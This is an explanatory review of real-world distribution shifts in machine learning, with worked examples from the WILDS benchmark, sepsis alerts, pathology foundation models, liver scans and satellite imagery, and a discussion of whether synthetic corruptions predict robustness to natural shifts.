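# Documenting real-world distribution shifts in medicine, satellite imagery, wildlife monitoring and text

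## What distribution shifts are, and whether artificial ones can stand in for real ones

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose a company trains a model to find tumours in microscope slides from a few hospitals, and another hospital then installs it. The new hospital stains its tissue a little differently, uses another scanner and treats different patients. A pathologist would hardly notice the differences, but the model may start to miss tumours or flag healthy tissue.

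Researchers can study such failures in two ways. They can collect natural shifts, meaning unmodified data from a new hospital, country, camera or year, or they can apply synthetic corruptions such as noise, blur or simulated fog to images they already have. Corrupting old images takes little work because they are already labeled, and it was long the default robustness test in image recognition. Researchers disagree on how well scores on corrupted images predict performance at a new hospital, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measure.

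### Domains and their weights

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, write the problem down as a mixture. Each source of data is a domain *d*: one hospital, say, or one camera. A domain has its own fixed distribution $P_d$ over inputs and correct answers. The training data and the data in use are both weighted sums of these distributions:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}\,P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}\,P_d$$

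The weights $q_d$ add up to one and give the share of the data that comes from each domain. A distribution shift changes only these weights. This setup can also describe changes within a hospital, because the same hospital before and after it buys a new scanner can count as two domains. The benchmark's land-use dataset similarly treats each pair of region and year as a domain.

Two standard problems follow from the formula. If every domain in use had weight zero in training, the task is domain generalization, as when the tumour model is used at a hospital absent from its training data. Researchers usually score models on this task by their average performance over the new domains. If every domain in use was already present in training and only the proportions differ, the problem is a subpopulation shift. Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases in group A and 80% in group B. If 90% of patients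 belong to A, its overall accuracy is 93.5%. In a clinic where half the patients belong to B, accuracy falls to 87.5%, although the model does as well on each group as before. Researchers therefore tend to judge models under subpopulation shift by their accuracy on the worst-served group, here 80%, because no change in the proportions can push overall accuracy below that.

Real cases often mix the two, for instance when a group makes up very little of the training data. The formula can technically describe concept drift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes, but it is hard to see how a model could learn in advance to cope with an abrupt case. Koh and colleagues point out that this can happen in medicine when clinical procedures or the definition of a label change. The formula also assumes that the data do not depend on the model, which is false for recommendation systems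 because their outputs affect the data collected next.

### The DistShift calls

In 2021 and 2022, the DistShift workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, invited descriptions of real-world distribution shifts. *Connecting Methods and Applications*, the 2021 call for papers, lists examples of such shifts from application areas as its first topic. The organisers especially wanted examples from fields that machine-learning researchers seldom discuss, and named education, sustainable development and conservation. Papers could characterize a shift and its effects without offering a new algorithm. The 2022 call repeats the list of topics word for word (NeurIPS, 2022).

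By contrast, few of the contributed talks, which the organisers picked from the submissions, started from an application, judging by their titles. In 2021 one of the four did, on detecting diabetic eye disease, and even that one was a benchmark of methods. In 2022 one of the six did, on predicting workers' careers. The other eight started from a method, a theorem or a general phenomenon. Applications were more common among the invited talks in 2022, where three of the six started from one (NeurIPS, 2022): the Earth system, errors in speech recognition, and maps of urban trees.

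The call from NeurIPS (2023) no longer invited work documenting a shift from an application. It focused on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, and all three of its example topics concerned them. The organisers still accepted work on other shifts.

### How to measure a gap

The drop in a model's performance between the site where it was trained and a new site can overstate the damage done by the shift, because the new site may simply be harder. *WILDS* gives the example of a model that counts wheat heads in overhead photographs. The model is trained on European fields and does worse on North American ones. But some regions grow their wheat more densely, and tightly packed heads are hard for any model to tell apart, wherever it was trained.

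The remedy is to hold the test set fixed and vary the training data. Ideally, one would train a second model only on data from the new site and test both models there. That takes as much labelled data from the new site as from the old ones, which almost nobody has. Koh and colleagues therefore use a mixed-to-test comparison where they can. They replace part of the training set with the same number of examples from the test domains, then score the models trained on the original and mixed sets on one test set from those domains. On the wheat data, the model trained on the mixed set reached 63.3% and the other reached 49.6%. Both were tested on the same fields, so harder fields cannot explain the 13.7-point gap. If anything, the method underestimates the effect of the shift, because the model trained on the mixed set has to fit both kinds of data at once.

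Only four of the ten main comparisons in the benchmark have this form. Three others compare scores on the training domains with scores on new ones, which is reasonable when there are hundreds of interchangeable domains split at random, as with wildlife cameras, but less reasonable when there are only a handful of hospitals. Two compare performance on the average user or group with performance on those the model handles poorly, and one uses a random split.

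A dataset that Koh and colleagues examined and then rejected shows most clearly what goes wrong without a fixed test set. It covers about half a million stops under New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy between 2009 and 2012 in which police officers suspected a pedestrian of carrying a weapon. The task is to predict from the officer's form whether the pedestrian had one. The researchers set the model's threshold so that it found 60% of all weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who were armed. Precision was 36.2% for white pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians.

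The gap between racial groups is real, but a mismatch between training and test groups did not cause it. To check for this kind of subpopulation shift, Koh and colleagues trained another model only on stops of Black pedestrians, with a training set of equal size. Its precision for Black pedestrians was 13.1%, slightly lower than before. When they did the same for the Bronx, the borough where the original model did worst, precision went from 7.5% to 7.4%. The groups with poor results were also not rare in the data, since Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Every model was trained on stops from 2009–2010 and tested on stops from 2011–2012, so the comparison cannot rule out that the passage of time hurt the performance of all of them.

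### What WILDS selects for

WILDS, presented in 2021, has become a common reference point for natural shifts. Its ten datasets cover tumour slides, wildlife cameras, satellite images, online comments, product reviews, wheat, cells, molecules and program code. Koh and colleagues chose them by three criteria: people who work in the field had to consider the setting realistic, the training data had to contain several labelled domains so that a method would have something to learn from, and the shift had to cause a large drop in performance.

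The last rule makes sense for a benchmark, since developers can't work on closing a performance gap that doesn't exist. But it also means that WILDS can't show how often real shifts reduce performance. The WILDS paper describes several datasets that were left out. In a large set of driving images, a model that recognised which kinds of object were present showed no substantial drop in performance across changes of weather, time of day or place, though other teams had found drops on the same images for harder tasks such as outlining objects. Several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, across years or product categories, produced only modest drops. A dataset on how proteins bind to DNA in different cell types did show a gap, but it was hard to interpret because the team could not train a model that worked on all cell types at once, even when the training data included them all.

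On the included datasets, three algorithms designed for robustness to shifts generally did no better than ordinary training, except on the set of online comments.

### Does robustness to noise carry over?

Koh and colleagues justified their effort partly by claiming that a model can withstand the image corruptions used in earlier benchmarks and still fail on a natural shift. The main evidence comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 models for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Some conditions used unmodified images: a new test set collected by the original procedure (ImageNetV2), photographs of household objects in unusual poses and settings (ObjectNet), and frames from videos. Others used 38 kinds of corruption at several strengths, or adversarial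 attacks, which are tiny changes computed to make a model misclassify an image.

Their important step was to separate robustness from plain accuracy. Model A scores 0.80 on the ordinary test set and 0.75 on the shifted one. Model B scores 0.90 and 0.76. B wins on the shifted data, yet it lost 14 points where A lost 5. To say which is more robust, one has to know what a model of that ordinary accuracy would normally score after the shift. Taori and colleagues estimate this with a curve β, fitted through the 78 models that had no special robustness training, and define effective robustness as

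$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1)$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose that ordinary models with 0.80 usually get 0.70 under the shift, and those with 0.90 get 0.80. (These two baselines are invented; the four scores are from the paper.) Then A has an effective robustness of +0.05 and B of −0.04. On ImageNetV2 the fitted curve described the ordinary models almost perfectly, so a good many reported gains in robustness were just gains in accuracy.

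With accuracy out of the way, they asked whether resistance to synthetic changes goes along with effective robustness to natural ones. Mostly it does not:

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to image corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
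| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The video frames are an exception, moderately strong for corruptions, which Taori and colleagues do not explain. The only intervention that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more diverse collections, and it helped little. In the best case, the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one model trained on 300 times the usual number of images gained nothing. Artificial changes in training did help in one case, where a model trained with heavy synthetic image transformations scored 11.2 points above its baseline on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

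A technique can raise effective robustness while making the model worse. On the worst frame among near-identical video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks beat the baseline by 6.7 points on average. Yet the versions built on one common network scored on average 8.5 points lower on those frames than the same network without that training. The curve β also needs checking, because higher ordinary accuracy can go with lower accuracy after the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that this can happen when training labels are noisy enough and the model fits the noise. It found the pattern on a satellite dataset as well as on coloured digits.

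### The case for synthetic tests

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) gave an early reply in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They suspected that the usual sets of corruptions contained too many near-duplicates. They sorted 40 corruptions into six families by whether training on one protects against another, then drew equally from each family. Across 21 models, the accuracy drop on these balanced sets correlated at about 0.71 to 0.80 with the drop on five natural benchmarks, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. They checked that the models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but they compared raw drops and did not subtract a fitted baseline.

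*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they are. The researchers tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on the Cityscapes set of street images. They scored the models on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions, and on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The average score under corruption correlated with the real-weather score at 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 for snow alone, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes.

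Their own results for fog and night are evidence against their conclusion that researchers need not photograph bad weather. With a correlation of 0.27, the synthetic test accounts for about 7% of the variation between models at night, and even with a correlation of 0.76 it accounts for only 58%. A correlation also doesn't measure how large the errors are. It may help to rank two models for a foggy road, but a carmaker can't use it to estimate how many pedestrians either one will miss.

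Still, the result does not contradict Taori and colleagues, because Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw scores. A better network does better on nearly everything, so scores on any two sets of street scenes tend to rise together. Effective robustness removes this shared effect. The fog results also suggest that overall network quality matters more than the match between artificial and real weather. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog (0.68) about twice as well as synthetic fog did, whereas synthetic fog should have been the better predictor if the match were what mattered. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from the same Mannheim group, repeats the claim with 76 segmentation models and also reports some correlation between ordinary performance and performance under corruption. Subtracting a baseline from the street-scene scores would show how much of the 0.76 remains.

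The other reason is that the shifts differ in kind. Software can imitate how snow changes pixels, at least well enough to cause errors in the same models. ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in the objects' orientation, the background and the camera's viewpoint, and adding noise or blur to an image changes none of these.

### Replies since 2025

Newer work has mostly made synthetic tests look like weaker stand-ins for real shifts. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark, is hardly a shift any more, because models now train on huge collections of web images that already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. High scores may show only that the model has seen such images before. Their replacement uses six bizarre distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. It separates models better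 than the older tests, and the best models match or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. But the distortions are unfamiliar because they are deliberately unlike anything found in the world, so the test does not imitate real conditions.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts (2025)* found that foundation models do well on datasets with controlled shifts but are often of limited use on real-world ones. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares image models trained in different ways, and their ranking on natural shifts does not hold on ImageNet-C, which uses synthetic corruptions. Two of the training methods were run only once, so this is at most a hint. Rankings can also differ among synthetic shifts. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), the ranking of models changes with the strength of a corruption, which a single overall score hides.

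Some developers have become more careful about what they claim for artificial shifts. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, uses artificial rain and snow tuned so that selected appearance statistics fall within the range of real weather photographs. The paper states that this does not test whether models would rank the same for robustness in real rain.

Synthetic tests are still useful, and Taori and colleagues say they do not want researchers to abandon them. Adversarial attacks are a security problem regardless of how models perform on ObjectNet. A corrupted image shows the same scene with the same label as the original, so, unlike with natural data, any loss of accuracy comes from the edit and not from a harder site. Researchers can also increase one factor at a time and see where a model fails. Gains from synthetic data sometimes carry over to real data. Koh and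 colleagues cite work in which training with artificial blur improved results on naturally blurry photographs.

Researchers can create an artificial shift only if they know what to imitate. Adding noise or blur, for example, can't reproduce a hospital's switch from one electronic record system to another, which Koh and colleagues list among the known causes of worse model performance in medicine.

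## Hospitals: sepsis alerts, tumour slides and liver scans

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to find patients at risk. Epic Systems, which supplies the hospitals' electronic records, developed the model. Every 15 minutes it computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

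Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed version 2 across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting as soon as each system switched it on. Their main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

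Version 2 reached 0.82 to 0.92. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was only 13% to 26%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
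| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis whom the model left unflagged (specificity) | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds matter most to a hospital that is about to install the model. An alert threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan, while the threshold that caught 60% at Emory was 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. This problem would not have shown up in the AUROC, which depends only on how a site's patients rank against each other.

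Version 1 kept running silently on the same patients, so the two versions can be compared directly. Its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. Earlier reports showed even worse performance for version 1. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that, in two Houston emergency departments in 2023, version 1 caught 14.7% of the cases that arose within six hours, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. If sepsis at any time during the stay counts, 31.4% of the same alerts were correct, but half of those came after the sepsis had begun.

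The positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. Bayes' rule gives the relation, with *p* for the share of patients who have sepsis and sensitivity for the share of cases caught:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

The model's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, falls when sepsis is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 10,000 patients at Michigan's rate of 4.1%, 410 have sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 246. It also flags 17% of the 9,590 others, about 1,630 people, so 246 of its 1,876 alerts are correct, or 13%. At a hospital with MetroHealth's rate of 1.8%, it would flag 108 of 10,000 patients correctly and about 1,669 incorrectly, so only 6% of its alerts would be correct.

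MetroHealth's real figure was 20%, because the model raised far fewer false alarms there than in Michigan. The study can't show how much of the spread between sites is due to the model transferring badly. Every site had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, so nobody knows what the untuned version would have scored there. The sites also had different mixes of patients. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where more of the sepsis starts after admission in people who are already very ill. Wong and colleagues think such cases are harder to predict, and these two sites had the lowest AUROCs.

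The figures also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned sites, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. This suggests that the untuned model has some predictive value at a new site, but measuring what tuning adds would require testing the tuned and untuned models at the same hospital.

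Their AUROC of 0.86 uses one score per stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. When they instead judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 24 alerts were false for every true one. Scoring by the hour instead of by the stay lowered the AUROC by 0.24, more than twice the spread between the four health systems. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, but they pooled all hours of the stay, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

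### Tumour slides

The causes of a shift are easier to study in microscope slides, because much of what differs between hospitals is visible in the image. The classic example is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, which contains images of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained a model to tell tumour from normal tissue. It scored 93.2% on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one, with large differences between repeated training runs. They did not run a mixed-to-test comparison on this dataset, so the new hospital's slides might simply have been harder to classify.

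A laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, stains them so that cells become visible, and scans them. Each step affects how the image looks. Stains come out paler or more purple depending on the recipe, and scanners differ in their optics, resolution, compression and software. Three of the five Camelyon hospitals used the same scanner model, and the other two each used a different one (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*). These differences are harmful when they correlate with the diagnosis. If one hospital sends mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, a model can score well in training by recognising the hospital.

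Most new pathology tools build on foundation models, which turn each image into a long list of numbers. Images with similar numbers are neighbours, and a simple classifier then learns the diagnosis from those numbers. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked whether neighbours tend to share a disease or a hospital. They took 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres, found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, and defined a robustness index:

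$$R=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same medical centre}}$$

Both counts are totals over all patches. If patches average 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. An index above 1 means that neighbours share a patch's cancer type more often than its centre. Of the ten public foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h and the first Virchow both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 came last with 0.74.

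The same paper shows how this leads to mistakes by tracing where the misleading neighbours came from when a nearest-neighbour classifier assigned a patch to the wrong cancer type. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same medical centre as the patch, compared with the fifth expected by chance.

PathoROB, a later and larger benchmark, has 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that built it with the company Aignostics and other partners, all 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits, and an image's hospital of origin could be predicted from their output with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

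PathoROB also has a "robustness index", but on a different scale. It ignores neighbours that share both the class and the hospital, since either could explain why they are close. The index is the share of informative neighbours that have the same class but come from another hospital, rather than a different class and the same hospital. It therefore runs from 0 to 1, with break-even at 0.5, and Virchow2's 1.2 has no equivalent on this scale. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier version of the study, in which the 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Filiot and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves and got similar values, with 0.469 for Phikon-v2 and 0.858 for Virchow2.

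The researchers then fine-tuned ten foundation models to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners, and the mean index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's output for the Camelyon images fell into clusters that partly matched the hospitals and did not match tumour status at all. Afterwards the reverse was true, even though the fine-tuning had used no images from those hospitals. Average performance on general pathology tasks also improved. However, the oldest model, Phikon, reached only 0.63. The paper also does not describe the fine-tuning method, so other laboratories can't repeat it.

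*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fills this gap with an open method. It uses a public dataset in which a laboratory stained neighbouring slices of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each slice on seven scanners. The training makes a model's numerical representations of the same spot of tissue more similar across stains and scanners, and those of different spots less similar. The PathoROB score rose for all seven models, mostly to about 0.9. The researchers also used this score to decide when to stop training, so its rise overstates the gain to expect on fresh data. Prediction of gene activity and classification of whole slides provide better evidence, because they played no part in that decision and both improved on average for every model.

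Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in this index. On the Camelyon images, most near neighbours share both class and hospital, and many images have no informative neighbour close enough to count. The index is therefore calculated from only 10% to 46% of the images, and from different ones for each model. Their replacement gives every image its own margin by comparing the distance to the nearest images of the same class from other hospitals with the distance to the nearest images of the other class from the same hospital. This hardly changes the ranking of models. But even for Virchow2, the best model on this dataset, the hospital counts at least as much as the disease in 12.9% of images. For Hibou-L, the worst, the figure is 99.3%. An average can thus hide a sizeable minority of patients for whom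 the hospital's signature dominates.

A model can also encode a hospital's signature and still make correct diagnoses. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours, varying the stains and scanners under controlled conditions. Several foundation models still performed fairly well, especially once the training set included a few slides with varied stains. A classifier is less likely to rely on the hospital's signature if its training data don't link hospital to diagnosis. When Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data that did contain such a link, those built on models with higher margins lost less accuracy. That supports using these scores to choose a foundation model, but the scores don't predict how many tumours a hospital will miss.

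### Liver scans

Doctors grade liver fibrosis, or scarring, from stage 1 to stage 4 (cirrhosis). Liu, Shi and colleagues (*How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?*, 2026) tested 11 methods for detecting cirrhosis in magnetic resonance scans and tried to separate the effect of different patients from other effects. The methods trained on 360 patients from two hospitals. The tests used 120 other patients from those hospitals and 70 from a third, which had its own scanner. With contrast-enhanced scans, the median method lost 19.6 AUC points (hundredths of the AUROC) at the new hospital.

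Some of that loss has nothing to do with the scanner. Stage 1 is easier to tell from cirrhosis than stage 3 is, and the hospitals had very different patients. At the original hospitals, 41 of the 57 test patients without cirrhosis were at stage 1. At the new one, only 5 of 23 were. Liu and colleagues therefore recalculated the score at the original hospitals, giving each patient without cirrhosis a weight so that the mix of stages matched the new hospital. The loss then splits in two:

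$$\underbrace{A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}}_{\text{total loss}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{old, reweighted}})}_{\text{case mix}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{old, reweighted}}-A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{the rest}}$$

Here *A* is the AUROC. The median case-mix part was 6.0 points and the median of the rest was 13.7. Each method's two parts add up to its total, but the medians need not add up to the median total, because each median can come from a different method.

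So roughly a third of the typical fall came from the patients' disease stages, and without adjusting for stage, all of it would have been attributed to the new site. The remaining 13.7-point fall is very uncertain, which is unsurprising given that the new hospital had only 23 patients without cirrhosis. The 11 estimates range from a gain of 5.3 points to a loss of 33.3, and only three have confidence intervals that exclude zero. The remaining fall also combines the effects of the scanner, its magnetic field strength, the scanning protocol and any differences between patients other than stage.

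Two radiologists read the same scans without knowing which hospital they came from, and they also did worse on the new ones. The one with three years' experience lost 9.8 points and the one with eight years lost 15.2. The median method lost only 4.4 points more than the senior radiologist, so part of the remaining drop may come from scans that are harder for anyone to read. However, the methods' scores also differed by a median of 12.2 points between two scanners of equal field strength at one of the original hospitals, a gap that is harder to attribute to the hospital. Each radiologist's scores differed by less than 6 points between those scanners.

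### Watching models in use

All these tests needed someone to establish the right answer. Once a model is in daily use, hospitals often don't even record what it predicted. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record of each use of a medical model that staff can later link to the patient's outcome. The largest of its four trials, in New York, logged 2.9 million records over 244 days for a model that predicts whether patients will turn up for appointments. The model performed worse during severe weather. A storm can keep people at home whatever their history of attendance, so the right prediction for the same patient record may be different that day. A comparison between hospitals would easily miss a shift that lasts a few days.

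In Bern, logs showed a fault in a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. The predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory test got older, from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside could not have seen this fault, because its effect was that alarms did not sound.

Outcomes can take a long time to arrive, so it could help a hospital to check whether its incoming data has changed. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tried this on the Camelyon17 images with a model that had never trained on them. They treated three of the hospitals as the reference and measured how far the images from the other two differed from it. On two of the four measures, both hospitals differed by about 25 times the normal variation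 within the reference. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other, even though the second hospital was about twice as far from the reference on a third measure.

The hospital where the AUROC rose appears, from its number of images, to be the one where the WILDS model had dropped to 70.3%. If so, its slides are not especially hard to classify, and the earlier drop had more to do with what the WILDS model had learned. The same shift can sharply lower one model's performance without lowering another's, so no measure of the images alone can predict how large the drop will be.

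Guan and Zhou had more success by examining the model's confidence. Its predicted probabilities clustered around 50% where it failed and were well separated where it did well. This method doesn't need correct labels, but the evidence for it comes from two hospitals, and it would miss errors like the one in BIFOLD's example, where a classifier labelled a malignant patch as normal with high confidence.

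## Satellite images: land use, poverty and crops

Satellites photograph all of Earth's land every few days, but labels for the images are scarce. Somebody has to visit a field to record its crop, or a household to count its possessions, and this happens far more often in some countries than in others. Developers therefore train a model on the places and years that have labels, then apply it to others.

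Training and test images differ in several ways at once. Buildings, crops and vegetation vary by place, and towns grow over the years. A field goes from bare soil to green to stubble within one season, and new satellites carry new sensors. In pathology, a laboratory can isolate one cause by staining and scanning the same tissue in many ways. Researchers using satellite images cannot vary a village's location on its own, so their studies depend heavily on how they divide the data into training and test sets.

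### Land use across regions and years

One of the WILDS datasets comes from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of over a million images from more than 200 countries. The task is to classify each image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use. Koh and colleagues trained a model on 76,863 images from before 2013 and tested it on 22,108 images from 2016 on. They also tested it on other images from the training years. Neither test set included locations used in training, but the training set and both test sets covered all five world regions.

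| Region | Accuracy, training years | Accuracy, 2016 on |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

On images from the training years, Africa was one of the two best-performing regions, so testing for regional bias on those images would not have revealed a problem in Africa. On later images, performance fell by 37 points in Africa and by 3 to 11 points in the other four regions.

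The later African images could be harder, so Koh and colleagues also ran a mixed-to-test comparison. With some later images in the training set, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% instead of 32.3%, so the shift caused a loss of at least 16 points. They conclude that a large gap between regions appears only when time has shifted as well. Their figures mostly support this, but the gap isn't negligible even with mixed years in training. The worst region was still 8.8 points below the average for all images, compared with 20.7 points without the later images.

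The reason accuracy fell so far in Africa is less clear. A shortage of examples can't be the whole reason, because Oceania also had very few and still had the highest accuracy. A new sensor, WorldView-3, came into service in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping then. Africa also has a different mix of land uses, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes than other regions. But the model had done well on earlier African images, so this difference could explain the fall only if it grew over time. Koh and colleagues suspect that buildings and infrastructure changed more in Africa than in other regions over the period, but they did not test this.

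### Household wealth in new countries

PovertyMap, another WILDS dataset, covers 19,669 villages and urban neighbourhoods in 23 African countries. The model receives an eight-channel satellite image, including one channel for nighttime lights, and predicts a survey-based index of household possessions. Koh and colleagues used five different splits of the countries, each time training on 13 or 14 and testing on others.

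Predicted and actual wealth had a correlation of 0.78 across all places in the new countries, close to the 0.82 in the training countries. But urban areas are much richer than rural ones, so a model can get a high correlation largely by distinguishing the two. Koh and colleagues therefore computed the correlation separately for urban and rural areas and took the lower one. It was 0.45 in new countries and 0.60 when the training set included villages from every country. The predictions therefore account for 20% and 36% of the variation in wealth, the squares of these correlations.

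Visible signs of wealth can differ between countries. In Kenya and Uganda, a metal roof suggests a richer household than a thatched one does, but in another country metal roofs may be a sign of poverty. A model can't learn this from images of the new country alone.

Part of the 0.15 gap may come from memorization. The mixed training set drew villages at random from all countries, so it probably included close neighbours of the test villages. Neighbouring villages tend to be similarly wealthy, and their images can overlap. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping images may let a model benefit from memorization in their tests within the training countries, and the same problem probably affects the mixed comparison.

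Newer results on both tasks come mainly from other datasets, which makes progress hard to measure. For land use, *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* found that CLIP, a general model trained on captioned web images, outperformed recent methods designed for new domains when it was given ordinary training. The dataset used there tests differences between regions, whereas the collapse in Africa also involved changes over time.

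*Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer poverty model, trained on series of images from about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. In areas kept apart from the training areas, it explained 75% of the variation (an R² of 0.75), near the top of the 0.56 to 0.76 range that eight recent papers report. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the WILDS model when its training set included every country. But the newer figure also pools urban and rural areas, so it doesn't show whether the weakness within each group remains.

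### Foundation models on new land

Satellite foundation models get their broad training from unlabelled images. Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, tested three of them on farmland in four US states. One task was to mark the pixels where the crop or land cover had changed between 2023 and 2024. The score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of flagged pixels that had really changed, with recall *R*, the share of changed pixels that the model flagged:

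$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Model | Minnesota | Iowa | North Carolina | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralGPT | 86 | 68 | 49 | 19 |
| Prithvi | 83 | 55 | 54 | 24 |
| SatMAE | 68 | 41 | 56 | 27 |

Shang and colleagues trained three models separately for each state and tested them elsewhere in the same state. In California, for instance, they trained around Rio Vista and tested around Bakersfield. They conclude that all three models degrade sharply under regional shift, but they can't show a drop because they give no score for held-out land in the training areas. All three models did worst in California, which may only mean that the task is harder there.

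F1 also depends on how much of the land changed. A model that flags every pixel has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of pixels that changed. Its F1 would be 82 if 70% of pixels changed, but 18 if 10% did. These shares are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't report the real ones. But the Minnesota areas grow mostly annual crops and the California areas grow many perennials, so changes are probably rarer in California. This could explain much of the spread in the table.

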